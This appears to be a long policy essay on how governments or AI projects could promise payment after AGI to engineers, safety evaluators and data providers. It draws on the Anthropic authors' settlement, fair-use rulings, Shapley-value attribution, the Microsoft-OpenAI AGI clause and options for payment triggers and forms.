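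People who join early should get larger claims, because the project is more likely to fail at that stage. Suppose a second engineer with $2 million joins when she thinks the project has a 60% chance of success instead of 20%. A promise of about $4 million would be worth as much to her as a promise of $50 million is to the first engineer. Company stock options also reward joining early. Anthropic's options from before 2024 let staff buy shares at an average of 52 cents, so early junior employees may end up richer than senior people who joined shortly before the listing.

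A large claim is better for attracting people than for keeping them. If the engineer's $50 million vests in four equal parts, the first $12.5 million is worth about $340,000 to her on joining, while the last adds only about $56,000. Even if the project's chance of success has risen to 60% by her fourth year, the last part would be worth only about $280,000, and another company could easily offer her more than that to leave. The project could instead hold back some cash and pay it at the end of each year.

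The terms for people who leave matter almost as much as the size of the claim. If they lose their whole claim, the government can save money by dismissing them shortly before AGI arrives. It might also dismiss them for an honest reason, such as AI taking over their work. If the engineer expected to lose her job after two years and keep only half her claim, she would value the offer at about $0.46 million instead of $0.6 million.

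The contract could avoid this by following a few rules:

- The claim vests every month from the start.
- Someone who resigns keeps what has vested.
- Someone whom the project dismisses because it no longer needs her keeps the whole claim.
- Someone whom it dismisses for serious misconduct loses the part that has not vested, but only after an independent panel has agreed.

The panel should also hear from anyone who thinks the project dismissed her for raising a safety concern.

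The claim should be partly transferable once it has vested, for the reasons given earlier. Staff who sold their whole claim would have no financial interest left in the project's success, so limiting sales to a quarter or a half of the claim seems sensible.

### Reasons to join besides pay

Forethought offers no evidence for its view that international control would attract researchers and make them accept arduous security rules, but parts of its plan might appeal to reluctant researchers. Members could forbid the AI from being loyal to any single country or person. Each founding member would hold part of the encrypted model weights, and decrypting them would require two thirds of the founders to agree. A researcher who feared helping one government dominate the world would have more reason to trust this project than a purely national one.

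The project would also fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than otherwise. Members would stop training frontier models for AI research elsewhere, so researchers who wanted to work at the frontier would have few other places to go. This might attract more people than profit shares would, and it could narrow the pay gap, since companies outside the project would have less use for such researchers. But people who join because they have no alternative are easier for the government to cheat later.

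An engineer who can't publish or describe her work for four years because of the security rules will find it harder to get another job, even if she trusts the project. The project could pay her salary for a year after she leaves and give her a statement of what she did that is cleared for release. Both would help her whether or not AGI arrived.

A project can also offer people worried about safety a way to be heard. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* recommends a formal channel for dissent in which someone else represents the objector, so that she can stay anonymous. The channel would have to resolve the disagreement, not just record it. This would cost little and might win over the kind of person Amodei is looking for.

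Engineers who plan to give their money away need different terms. According to Mint's account of the listing, Anthropic adds three shares for every one that an early employee pledges to charity, up to half of her vested shares. A foundation could make a similar offer on post-AGI claims. Engineers who plan to donate would value this offer more than those who plan to spend the money.

### Paying safety evaluators in cash

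A safety evaluator who holds a claim that pays only if the project succeeds loses money if she finds that the AI is too dangerous to deploy. Companies already have a version of this problem. OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness, a senior role dealing with AI risk, at $555,000 a year plus equity, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Outpaces Tech Companies With $1.5 Million Stock Compensation Per Employee*. Shares give an evaluator some reason to be careful, because they can fall after an accident. A claim that pays only after AGI gives her less reason, because stopping the project would make the claim worthless.

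Her conflict of interest would grow as the project got closer to success. When the project hires her, the $50 million promise is worth about $0.6 million to her. Suppose that four years later the project needs only her approval to build AGI. If she still sees an 80% chance that the legal order survives and a 50% chance that the government then pays, the promise is worth about $5.4 million to her if she approves and nothing if she refuses.

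The project can avoid this by paying evaluators entirely in cash from the start. An extra $150,000 a year for four years would replace the claim for someone with $2 million, at a cost of $15 million a year for 100 evaluators. A company would have to spend more, because its shares are worth more to staff than the government's promise. OpenAI's stock compensation averages $1.5 million per employee, so replacing it with cash for 100 evaluators would cost $150 million a year. OpenAI could afford this, since it recently spent about $7 billion buying back shares from its staff.

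The project also has to decide who counts as an evaluator. *Safety Features* recommends a team that monitors risks, separate from the people who manage them, and a board with the power to approve or refuse new training runs. Board members and anyone else who makes the final decision should be paid in cash too, because an impartial monitoring team is of little use if the people reading its reports are biased. An engineer who moved into one of these jobs would first have to sell her claim or exchange it for a sum that didn't depend on the project's success. This would make it harder to move good engineers into safety work, especially if their claims had become valuable.

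Paying evaluators in cash doesn't make them fully independent, because they may still want to keep their jobs and their friends may hold claims. *Safety Features* also proposes letting ordinary technical staff trigger an emergency pause, and the project couldn't afford to pay all of them in cash. The project could at least add interest to their claims during a pause, so that stopping for a few months wouldn't cost them much.

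### How automated research shortens the useful period

A promise can attract human researchers only while their work still affects whether the project succeeds. That period may be short. In September 2026 Anthropic's Claude models wrote 90% of the contributions to the company's code, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. In the third quarter, the average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day as in 2024.

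Both figures come from a prospectus intended to sell shares, and neither measures research progress. An engineer can produce 45 times as much code without making 45 times as many discoveries, and someone still has to decide what to build and check whether it works. Anthropic has so far hired many more people while automating much of their programming, growing from about 940 employees at the end of 2024 to 5,300 in September 2026.

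That could change if AI learns to do the rest of the work. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi interprets the company's core business plan as recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, and says Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it. If the plan succeeds, the value of another human researcher could fall sharply well before AI can do every other job in the economy. The project would then stop needing its engineers before it reached AGI in the strict sense, and could be tempted to cut their claims years before payment was due.

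A project that expects this should recruit early and let claims vest over perhaps two years instead of four. The shorter period also makes people cheaper to attract. The engineer with $44 million would give up $3 million of company pay instead of $6 million. At a 14.4% chance of payment, a promise of about $26 million would make up for that, down from $63 million. This assumes that the company would stop needing her at about the same time.

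Before granting a new claim, the project should also consider how much compute it could buy with that claim instead. As AI does more of the research, another data centre may speed up the work more than another hundred engineers. People who can choose research directions or spot mistakes in the AI's reasoning will probably stay useful for longer than people who mainly write code, so they should get the largest claims. Many of the people the project still needs near the end may be checking whether its AI is safe, and they should be paid in cash.

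## Setting terms for data providers and measuring their share

A promise to pay for data after AGI is built can get a project more data only if the project needs the provider's agreement to obtain it. An AI company can buy a novel, or download a pirated copy, and train a model on it before the novelist has heard of the project. Promising her money afterward can repay her, but it doesn't affect whether the project gets the book. If a hospital's records have never left the building, the project can get them only if the hospital agrees, so an offer of payment can add to the project's data.

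### Why some data providers can wait

Several projects can use the same data at once, while an engineer or a chip can work on only one project at a time. A hospital that licenses its records to a government can license them to a company the next day, unless the contract forbids it. If the records already exist, the hospital gives up little by accepting a later payment. But a doctor who writes thousands of new diagnoses for the project gives up working hours, and will want cash for them.

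Risk also reduces the value of small claims by a smaller percentage than that of large ones. Suppose a writer has $100,000 in savings and a project promises her $10,000 for her unpublished notebooks. At the 8% chance of payment used earlier, the expected payment is $800. By the same method, the promise is worth about $765 to her, or 96% of the expected payment, compared with 15% for the engineer's $50 million. The promisor therefore gets more for its money from many small promises than from a few huge ones, until the cost of finding and paying many people outweighs the advantage.

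Data providers have little power to enforce a promise, however. The project can keep a copy of anything they hand over, and a frontier model learns from so many texts that withdrawing one novel would hardly affect it. A hospital that sends new records every month keeps some leverage, at least until AGI can run its own medical studies.

### How companies get data now

Some companies buy copies. Anthropic bought millions of printed books, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge approves Anthropic's $1.5-billion settlement with authors* (2026). Others license the material. The US Copyright Office found in May 2025 that licensing deals for AI training were emerging in certain sectors, according to The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026).

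Companies can also pay people to write new material, but this doesn't seem to settle who owns the material those people start from. ROSS Intelligence, a start-up building a legal search engine, sought a licence for the content of Westlaw, a rival service owned by Thomson Reuters. Thomson Reuters refused, according to Legal 500's *AI Training And Fair Use After The First Appellate Ruling* (2026). ROSS then hired a firm to prepare about 25,000 training memos, each pairing a legal question with passages from court opinions. The firm based the questions on headnotes, short summaries of points of law written by Westlaw's editors, and Thomson Reuters sued.

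### Anthropic's settlement with authors

The largest payment so far for old data came from a lawsuit. Anthropic had saved more than 7 million pirated books, according to The Indian Express's *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement of copyright lawsuit*. Authors sued in 2024, the company agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion, and a judge gave the settlement final approval on 20 July 2026. The table uses the arithmetic in Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026).

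| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Settlement fund | $1,500 million |
| Lawyers' fees | $101.6 million |
| Expenses and administration | $20.9 million |
| Awards to the three lead plaintiffs | $45,000 |
| Left for authors and publishers | $1,377.5 million |
| Works claimed | 440,490 |
| Payment per work | $3,127 |
| Author's half, if a publisher still holds rights | $1,564 |

The *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2025) covers a list of works that grew to 482,460. That is far fewer than 7 million, partly because a book qualified only if it had a standard book number and a timely US copyright registration. Owners claimed over 91% of the listed works. Lawyers and administration cost about $278 per claimed work, which is tolerable for a payment of $3,127 but would take more than a third of a promise worth $765.

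In return, Anthropic got a release from claims over downloading, scanning, storing and using the listed books, including for training, up to 25 August 2025. The release doesn't cover its models' outputs, and it isn't a licence for future training. Infobae's *Anthropic inicia el pago de USD 1.500 millones a escritores tras demanda* (2026) adds that Anthropic agreed to destroy the downloaded files.

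Repaying people for old data can therefore benefit a promisor by freeing it from lawsuits. An AGI project could ask owners to release their claims now in return for money after AGI. Those with strong claims would presumably insist on cash now. About 350 authors left the settlement, hoping to recover more through their own lawsuits.

The $3,127 paid per work is a poor guide to what a book is worth to an AI company. Every work earned the same amount, regardless of how much it improved Claude. Writer Beware gives $750 as a common award per work in copyright cases and $150,000 as the legal maximum for wilful infringement. At those rates, damages for all the listed works would total between about $360 million and $72 billion, so the $1.5 billion settlement mainly reflects what each side feared from a trial. Anthropic's staff hold shares and options worth 155 times as much as the settlement, but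 they bargained over their pay before doing the work.

The agreement also let Anthropic pay in four instalments. The last two, of $450 million each, would fall due early if it sold at least $5 billion of preferred shares or raised at least $10 billion by going public. It raised about $93.5 billion in November 2026, and Entangled Text's *Anthropic's $81.3 billion IPO makes the last $450 million owed to authors* (2026) reports that this made the final instalment due within 30 days. A post-AGI promise could include a similar term to pay contributors sooner if the promisor became rich before AGI arrived.

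Authors and publishers have disputed how to divide the money. NDTV's *Why Authors And Publishers Are Fighting Over Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Payout* reports that HarperCollins claimed part of the payment for a book by April Henry, although the rights had returned to her in 2007. Textbook authors receive only 10% to 15% of the payment for their books. The first payments went out in late November 2026, more than four years after the download date given in the agreement. A promisor could avoid some of these disputes by recording, when it acquires the data, who owns each item and how co-owners will divide any payment.

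### What the courts have decided

How much a promisor must offer for published work depends on whether training on that work requires permission. American courts decide this under fair use, a rule that allows some copying without the owner's consent. They had not settled the question by November 2026.

In the Anthropic case, Judge William Alsup ruled that training on books was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Two days later, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for Meta, but only because the thirteen authors offered too little evidence that AI-written books would flood their market. He warned that such copying would often be illegal and that companies would generally need to pay.

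On 29 September 2026, in the first federal appeals court decision on whether AI training is fair use, the Third Circuit held that ROSS's training was not, because the company had used Westlaw's headnotes to build a direct competitor. Mondaq's *Third Circuit Addresses Fair Use In AI Training* stresses how limited the ruling is. ROSS's tool only returned passages from existing opinions, and the court distinguished it from AI that writes new text.

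The appeals court also counted harm to a developing market for licensing headnotes as training data. Chhabria had rejected a similar argument. The argument risks being circular, since an owner loses a licence fee only if the company needed a licence, which is what the court has to decide. If other courts accept it anyway, each new licensing deal will strengthen the case that AI companies have to pay.

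The next important ruling may come in the combined cases against OpenAI in New York. OpenAI asked the judge on 4 September to hold that training on news articles is fair use. The Rio Times's automated newsroom surveyed the cases and found no decision as of 5 November.

If OpenAI and other developers win in court, a project could buy one copy of each book and owe its author nothing more. Paying her after AGI would be a gift, and the project would do better to spend the money on unpublished data. If the developers lose, owners could refuse permission, and a promise of later payment might help persuade them to give it. Until the courts decide, a project that makes such a promise is partly paying for legal certainty.

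### Dividing a payout by contribution

Suppose a project earns $100 billion from an AI trained on web text, books and worked solutions that experts wrote for the project, and its owners want to divide the money according to what each source contributed. The simplest test is to remove one source and see how much profit falls. But web text and books teach a model many of the same things, so each looks less important when the other is still in the training data.

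The Shapley value, a method from game theory, deals with this by imagining that the sources join one at a time. It credits each source with the profit it adds on joining, and then averages this over every possible order. With invented numbers, suppose the project would earn these amounts from each combination:

| Data used | Profit |
|---|---|
| Web text only | $60 billion |
| Books only | $30 billion |
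| Expert solutions only | $0 |
| Web text and books | $70 billion |
| Web text and expert solutions | $90 billion |
| Books and expert solutions | $60 billion |
| All three | $100 billion |

Three sources can join in six orders. The next table shows what each adds, in billions of dollars.

| Order of joining | Web text | Books | Expert solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web, books, experts | 60 | 10 | 30 |
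| Web, experts, books | 60 | 10 | 30 |
| Books, web, experts | 40 | 30 | 30 |
| Books, experts, web | 40 | 30 | 30 |
| Experts, web, books | 90 | 10 | 0 |
| Experts, books, web | 40 | 60 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 55 | 25 | 20 |

The averages always add up to the full $100 billion. Crediting each source with the value lost when it alone is removed would give web text $40 billion, books $10 billion and expert solutions $30 billion, leaving $20 billion unassigned.

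The Shapley value works better for repaying old data than for buying new data. If the project already has web text and books, the expert solutions add $30 billion, so the project should be willing to pay up to that much for them. The least it has to offer depends on what the experts' time costs and who else wants it. The Shapley value gives $20 billion, which is neither of these limits.

The method is also little help in dividing profits between data and everything else. Suppose AGI is worth $100 billion and needs data, chips and engineers, so that without any one of them it is worth nothing. Under the Shapley value, each gets a third. If the chips come from two firms and the project needs both, there are four indispensable parties and each gets a quarter. The data providers lose about $8 billion because of how the chip industry is organised. A promisor should therefore negotiate the total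 for data and use measurement, if at all, to divide that total among the providers.

### The cost and error of measuring

To calculate the three values exactly, the project would have to train a model on each of the seven combinations. Twenty sources have over a million combinations, and for 440,490 books the number has more than 130,000 digits. A project can test a random sample of orders instead, but halving the error takes four times as many orders. The effect of a single book is probably smaller than the random difference between two training runs on the same data.

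Researchers have developed ways to estimate contributions without retraining. Influence functions predict how a trained model's outputs would change if one more text were added to its training data. Grosse and colleagues applied them to models with up to 52 billion parameters in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023). *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (2024), by Wang and colleagues, approximates Shapley values while the model is training, and the fastest version of its method adds almost nothing to the running time.

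These methods save compute by approximating the effect of removing data. The direct way to check them is to retrain the model without the data, which takes the compute they were meant to save, so on the largest models nobody can easily tell how wrong an individual author's estimate is. The methods also measure changes in a model's predictions rather than in profits. A medical archive might barely change the average prediction and still be the reason hospitals buy the product.

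Large sources are easier to assess. Before buying an archive, a project could train two small models, one with a sample of the archive and one without, and base the size of the claim on the difference in their performance. The archive may affect a large model differently, but both sides would at least agree on the result before the data changed hands, while the owner could still refuse. If they waited until after AGI to measure, the promisor would control the model, the training records and the money.

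### Simpler ways to divide the money

A promisor can avoid most of this by choosing a cruder rule. Suppose it sets aside 1% of a $500 billion annual profit for data, or $5 billion a year. The table shows how widely each rule would spread the money.

| Rule | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares for about 340 million Americans | About $15 each a year | Gives nobody a reason to supply data |
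| Equal payment per work, for 440,490 works | About $11,350 per work a year | Treats a pamphlet like an encyclopedia |
| Payment by use | Depends on how often the AI consults each source | Misses what the model learned in training |
| Negotiated claims for 100 large providers | $50 million each a year on average | Leaves out small owners |

Payment per work was good enough for Anthropic's settlement because the list of books was fixed. For new data, it would encourage people to split one book into ten. Payment by use works when an AI looks up a document and can record the lookup. It rewards useful material, though an owner could send fake queries to raise her share.

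The negotiated claims would bring in the most new data, because $50 million a year might persuade a hospital group or a scientific publisher to open its archive. Experts who write new material should mostly get cash. For old published work, a promisor can probably do no better than a single payment per work in return for a release. But much training data is web text by people nobody can trace, which is one reason several politicians and companies would pay the public as a whole.

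### Paying the public as a whole

A data dividend is a regular payment to the public for the data its members have supplied. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) gives part of the rationale, arguing that sharing AI profits acknowledges the human work behind AI, including the centuries of effort that produced its training data. No registry could identify everyone who contributed, and many of them are dead.

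Senator Bernie Sanders uses this argument to support a much larger transfer. On 18 June 2026 he introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*. In its findings, he calls AI a public resource and accuses a few oligarchs of having "essentially stolen" the creative work of hundreds of millions of people. The bill would require AI companies with more than $200 million in annual AI receipts to issue enough new shares for a public fund to own half of each company. A seven-member commission would vote the fund's shares.

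*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, a press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, estimates that paying out 5% of the fund each year could give every American more than $1,000. Those payments would use the whole 5%, or $350 billion, leaving nothing for the health care, education and housing that the bill also mentions. The fund might also struggle to raise the cash, because under the bill payouts must not require it to sell its shares. Most of the money would therefore have to come from company dividends, and TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants* describes OpenAI and Anthropic as loss-making.

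The bill did not yet have a number when Sanders released the text, and Mollenkamp (2026), in *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders*, judged it unlikely to become law. The proposal still matters to other contributors because it would also require new public shares to match any that staff received later, including from awards made before the tax. An engineer's promised shares could therefore lose half their value.

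OpenAI made a narrower proposal in April 2026, calling for a public wealth fund to give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth, according to the Associated Press' *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership* (2026). The Algorithm, MIT Technology Review's AI newsletter, later described a Financial Times report that Sam Altman was discussing a 5% government stake in OpenAI with President Trump. It valued the stake at about $320 in shares per American household. If a fund paid out 5% a year, as Sanders proposes, each household would get about $16 a year. The newsletter's author saw little sign of a concrete plan and thought the proposals worked "more as a story than a policy".

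He also suggests that a free public stake could serve as belated compensation for the work that AI learned from. A payment for data would go to the people who supplied it and come from the companies that used it. Sanders's tax would also fall on makers of AI chips and advanced robots, even if they had never trained a model on anyone's writing, and a company that had licensed all its data would pay the same rate as one that had pirated it. The benefits would go to Americans, including those who had never published anything, but not to a Brazilian novelist whose books had trained the models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly favours putting any government stakes in AI companies into accounts for American children, who have supplied very little of the training data.

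These plans are better understood as taxes or gifts that share the gains from AI, and the origin of the data is one argument for them. Like other ways of sharing with everyone, they would not bring in new data. A government could trade part of a public stake for data by offering a state or city a larger stake if it opens its health or school records to the project, with safeguards for the people in those records.

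## Defining when payment falls due and in what form

Every contributor needs a payment trigger that the promisor can't postpone. The choices are a capability test, a ruling by an expert panel, a profit or output threshold, and a fixed date. Microsoft and OpenAI's partnership has tried the last three.

### The AGI clause between Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019. The Decoder describes a clause in that year's contract that let OpenAI cut off Microsoft's access to its technology if OpenAI's board determined that it had built AGI. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is looser than Forethought's definition, which requires AI to do essentially all such work at a lower cost. OpenAI's board could therefore have freed the company from its obligations sooner by declaring AGI early,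 or extended Microsoft's access by declaring it late.

OpenAI and Microsoft later added a financial test for AGI. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, quotes a report by The Information on an undisclosed 2023 agreement. Under that agreement, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

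The profit test is less precise than it sounds, because the ability to generate profits is a forecast, and OpenAI could have claimed it long before earning the money. A test of actual profits would have been met very late, since OpenAI did not expect its first annual profit until 2029, according to The Decoder. Thurrott's *Microsoft, OpenAI Tied AGI Metric to Profits, Not Intelligence* concludes that the clause favoured Microsoft, which collected 20% of OpenAI's revenue in the meantime.

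Even with this test, OpenAI and Microsoft continued to disagree. Sam Altman and other OpenAI executives reportedly believed they were close to being able to declare AGI, while Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella doubted that anyone could reach it, according to OODA Loop. Fortune (2025) says that OpenAI alone could still decide whether AGI had been reached, and that Microsoft reportedly feared a premature declaration. Microsoft could veto OpenAI's plan to restructure its for-profit arm, and The Information reported that Microsoft withheld approval to get the AGI clause removed. An engineer who objected to how her payment trigger was defined would have no such veto.

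In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had built AGI. Under the terms listed in Microsoft (2025), verification would end Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue and its exclusive rights. Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end then or in 2030, whichever came first, but it could use OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including any built after AGI. The new terms still gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early, but they greatly reduced what Microsoft would lose.

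Under these published terms, the panel would act only after OpenAI had declared AGI. That made sense in this contract, where the danger was a premature declaration. With a promise to pay contributors, the danger is a late declaration or none at all, because the promisor saves money by staying silent. If a government copied the procedure and never declared AGI, it would never owe the engineer anything. Contributors therefore need the right to convene the panel themselves.

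In April 2026, after six months, the companies replaced the panel clause with dates. According to Microsoft (2026), OpenAI's payments now run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap, and Microsoft's licence runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026) quotes a person familiar with Microsoft's position as saying, "We gave up exclusivity in return for certainty". Under the published terms, neither company now gains by declaring AGI early or late.

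Two well-advised companies thus dropped the AGI trigger without ever using it. A public project can't simply do the same, because OpenAI has revenue to share every year, while the project may have nothing to pay with until it succeeds.

### The four triggers compared

The table is an assessment of how each trigger would work in a promise to contributors.

| Trigger | Who could manipulate it | When it pays | If AGI arrives gradually | If another developer is first |
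|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability test | The promisor, by withholding its best system | Early if the test is easy, very late if it covers every job | Can pay in steps as scores rise | Pays nothing if it covers only the promisor's AI |
| Expert panel | Whoever appoints the members or controls their evidence | After the ruling, perhaps following a long argument | Members may disagree for years | Depends on the question the contract puts to them |
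| Profit threshold | The promisor's accountants | Once AI has earned enough, possibly years after AGI | Can rise with profits | Probably pays little |
| Fixed date | The promisor, by moving income past the date | On the date, with or without AGI | No effect | Still pays, if the promisor has the money |

An output threshold, such as national output growing by 20% in a year, would trigger payment even if another developer built AGI. But if a government made the promise, its own statisticians would measure the output.

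A trigger that pays everything at once works poorly if AI progresses gradually. Under the strict definition, a panel could rule in good faith that AGI had not arrived because robots still couldn't repair a roof cheaply, even though AI had replaced every engineer on the project. A promisor can reduce this problem by paying part of the claim at an earlier milestone.

Suppose $5 million of the engineer's $50 million falls due when AI passes a test covering half of all jobs. She gives this a 40% chance, including the 20% chance that the project goes on to build AGI. If the other odds stay the same and the government makes either both payments or neither, the promise is worth about $0.87 million to her instead of $0.6 million. A government that keeps its word should expect to pay $0.8 million more for that extra $0.27 million of value to her. This is a much better rate than on the original claim,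 which it expects to cost $8 million and which is worth only $0.6 million to her. However, the government would need income by the time of the milestone.

The contract must also specify whose AGI triggers payment. If any developer's AGI does, the engineer is insured against losing her job to a rival's system, but the government could owe her money just after losing the race. It could prepare for this by holding shares in several AI companies. If only the project's own AGI triggers payment, the government takes less risk, but the engineer's claim is worth less.

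### The draft treaty's committee and deadline

Under Forethought's draft treaty for an international project, an expert committee would decide, "if necessary", when AI has crossed the line into AGI. The draft does not specify who appoints the committee or who may call on it. Neither question is on the draft's list of major decisions, so the United States, with 52% of the votes, could apparently decide both alone.

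The committee's ruling affects the deadline for members to replace their interim arrangement with a definitive one. If AGI arrives in 2032, the deadline is 2037. If it arrives in 2043, or hasn't arrived by 2045, the deadline is 2045. The 2045 limit stops a member from delaying forever by disputing whether AGI exists. But the draft has no rule for what happens if members fail to agree by the deadline. The smaller founders should ask for the interim shares to continue in that case.

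The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 is a precedent for postponing part of a bargain. It provided for a review after 30 years, partly because the signatories didn't know how valuable Antarctica's resources would prove. Forethought thinks this may have made the treaty possible, but warns that parties who know a deal will soon expire may race to strengthen their positions before the next one.

Under the draft, the committee decides when AI crossed the threshold, so it could presumably choose a date in the past. A promise to contributors should explicitly allow this and add interest. At 10% a year, a ruling two years late would raise the engineer's $50 million to $60.5 million, so the government would gain little by stalling.

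### Profit thresholds tied to world output

Under the Windfall Clause, a company's obligation depends on its profits as a share of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, so no one has to rule on whether AGI exists. For example, a company that makes a profit of $3 trillion in a year when world output is $150 trillion has profits equal to 2% of gross world product. As with income tax, each rate applies only to the profits within its bracket.

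| Profits as a share of world output | Rate | Profits in the bracket | Amount owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | $150 billion | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $1,350 billion | $13.5 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $1,500 billion | $300 billion |
| Above 10% | 50% | $0 | $0 |
| Total | | $3,000 billion | $313.5 billion |

The company owes about 10% of its profits. O'Keefe and colleagues include the 1% bracket so that companies make small payments as they approach a windfall. These payments would show that the companies intend to be bound, and would test whether the clause works. Small early payments would also help contributors, because a company that has already made several on time is easier to believe when it owes a large one.

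The brackets also protect recipients against inflation. If all prices double, world output and the company's profits both double in money terms, and so does the payment. But if AGI doubles real output to $300 trillion while the company still earns $3 trillion, its profits fall to 1% of the total and it owes only $27 billion. O'Keefe and colleagues want the payment to depend on the size of the windfall relative to the economy, which is reasonable for a gift to humanity. But it would be a bad deal for an engineer who has already done her work, because she would lose over nine tenths of her payment when the rest of the economy grew.

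The company could owe the same $27 billion in total by splitting in half. Each half would earn $1.5 trillion, or 1% of the original world output, and owe $13.5 billion. A contract can close this loophole by treating all companies under common ownership, or descended from the same promisor, as one company.

Profits alone are an unsafe trigger for a government project, which might use AGI for defence or give it away, and never report a profit. It would work better if part of the claim fell due automatically as profits rose, and the rest when a panel found that AGI exists. Any tenth of the contributors could call the panel, and from a fixed date it would have to meet every year even if nobody called it.

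### Money, shares, access or new resources

A promisor can pay everything it owes and still leave the contributor with very little. Willison quotes a 2023 joke by the columnist Matt Levine in which OpenAI pays its investors their capped return, says "bye", and then creates such abundance that nobody lacks anything. Different changes could affect the value of each form of payment.

| Form | If prices change | If taxes rise | If ownership rules change |
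|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sum | Inflation reduces what it buys | A special tax can take most of it | It may no longer buy the assets she wants |
| Shares | Profits may rise with prices | Company taxes reduce dividends | The state can take or dilute them |
| AI access | Keeps its usefulness, but is worth little if access becomes cheap | Usually harder to tax than cash | The provider or a regulator can switch it off |
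| New resources | May rise far faster than other prices | Yearly taxes may force her to sell | She may be unable to own or sell them |

Linking a fixed sum to consumer prices can backfire. If AGI cuts the cost of living by 80%, the engineer's $50 million becomes $10 million, although a house on the best beach may cost as much as before. The contract should therefore let the sum rise with prices but never fall. It could also promise an amount after tax, though this protects less against a government that can change both the tax and the promise.

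New resources are things that AGI makes valuable and that nobody owns today, such as rights to sunlight in space. The radio spectrum is a precedent. People treated the first serious proposal to auction it as a joke, but the first American auction raised more than $600 million and later ones raised tens of billions.

Whether a contributor needs a specific claim on such resources depends on how governments allocate them. Forethought considers three possibilities:

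- If governments auction the resources, money is enough, because she can bid with her $50 million.
- If each citizen gets an equal certificate, and the certificates make up most of the world's wealth, her $50 million may be trivial by comparison. A government could promise her extra certificates because it would issue them. A company would be promising something it doesn't yet own, and courts may refuse to enforce that.
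- If nobody can trade the resources, a promisor can offer only influence over their use, and most democracies forbid people to sell their votes.

The draft treaty commits its members to give countries in good standing "a fair share of newly-valuable resources". Without a percentage or a list of resources, a country would struggle to prove that its share was unfair.

Since nobody knows which form of payment will hold its value, a contributor could ask to choose the form once the trigger occurs. The engineer might take either $50 million or her share of the profits. Having the choice is worth at least as much to her as either one alone, but it costs the promisor more, so she should expect to be offered less of each.

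### How dilution shrinks a claim

Dilution happens when a company issues new shares, making each existing share a smaller part of the company. Microsoft held 32.5% of OpenAI's for-profit arm before counting the latest funding rounds and about 27% after them. Its percentage fell by about a sixth, but the new investors had put money into the company, so Microsoft was not necessarily worse off.

Whether new shares reduce the engineer's income depends on their price. Suppose she holds one of the AGI project's 100,000 shares, which brings her $5 million a year when profits are $500 billion. If the project sells 25,000 new shares to buy compute, and this raises profits to $625 billion, she still gets $5 million. If it instead gives 100,000 new shares to government departments for nothing, she gets only $2.5 million, even though the government has kept the literal terms of its promise to her.

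A claim to a fixed percentage of profits protects its holder from dilution, but it makes later investors bear all of the dilution, which could make it harder to pay for the next training run. A better compromise is to let the project issue new shares only at a price that an independent appraiser considers fair. Forethought's plan reserves 23% of the equity for later buyers from the start, so founders know how far those sales will reduce their percentages. If the project sold all 23% and still needed money, the founders would need the protection of an independent appraisal.

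### A checklist of other terms

A contract that may not pay for ten years or more should also settle the following:

- **Successor bodies.** Any agency, company or state that takes over the AGI or most of its income also takes over the promise. Otherwise, the government could move the AGI to a new agency and leave the old one with nothing but debts.
- **Mergers and splits.** After a merger, an independent appraiser converts old claims into new ones of equal value. After a split, each part is liable for the whole debt.
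- **Death.** The claim passes to the contributor's heirs. If she dies before it has fully vested, the simplest rule is to treat her like someone whom the project no longer needs, so her heirs keep all of it.
- **Disputes.** The promisor pays any undisputed amount immediately. Each side picks one arbitrator, those two pick a third, and they rule within six months. Forethought suggests using AI systems as arbiters, with both sides agreeing beforehand on the question and on tests of the system's fairness. The promisor's own AI should not have this job.
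- **Caps.** Forethought suggests that people might be allowed to pledge no more than, say, 10% of their eventual claim on future resources, so that one foolish deal can't ruin them. The promisor needs a cap too, perhaps 20% of profits for all contributors together, or it could promise the same money several times over.
- **Voiding a bad bargain.** Courts can already release people from contracts because of duress, mistake or grossly unfair terms, but poor judgement alone is not enough. Forethought suggests letting the parties agree that a future AI model may void a deal that was unwise given what they could have known when they signed. Only individual contributors should have this right. After AGI, $50 million for four years' work will look absurdly generous, and a government could use the same rule to escape paying. If the engineer voids her contract, she should receive cash for the work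 she has done.

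## How the promise can fail after AGI

The engineer could end up with nothing after the project succeeds, even if the promise has a clear trigger and a sensible form of payment. The table lists five ways this could happen and signs that might warn her of each. The signs are inferences, because no promise of this kind has come due yet.

| Failure | Example | Early signs |
|---|---|---|
| The promisor cannot pay | Rivals also build AGI and competition wipes out the project's profits | It has promised more than it could plausibly earn, or borrows from lenders who rank ahead of contributors |
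| The promisor will not pay | The government has the money and refuses | It disputes or delays small payments that it could easily afford |
| Someone who never promised takes over | Another company controls the AGI | The promisor moves models, chips or staff to a body that has not signed the promise |
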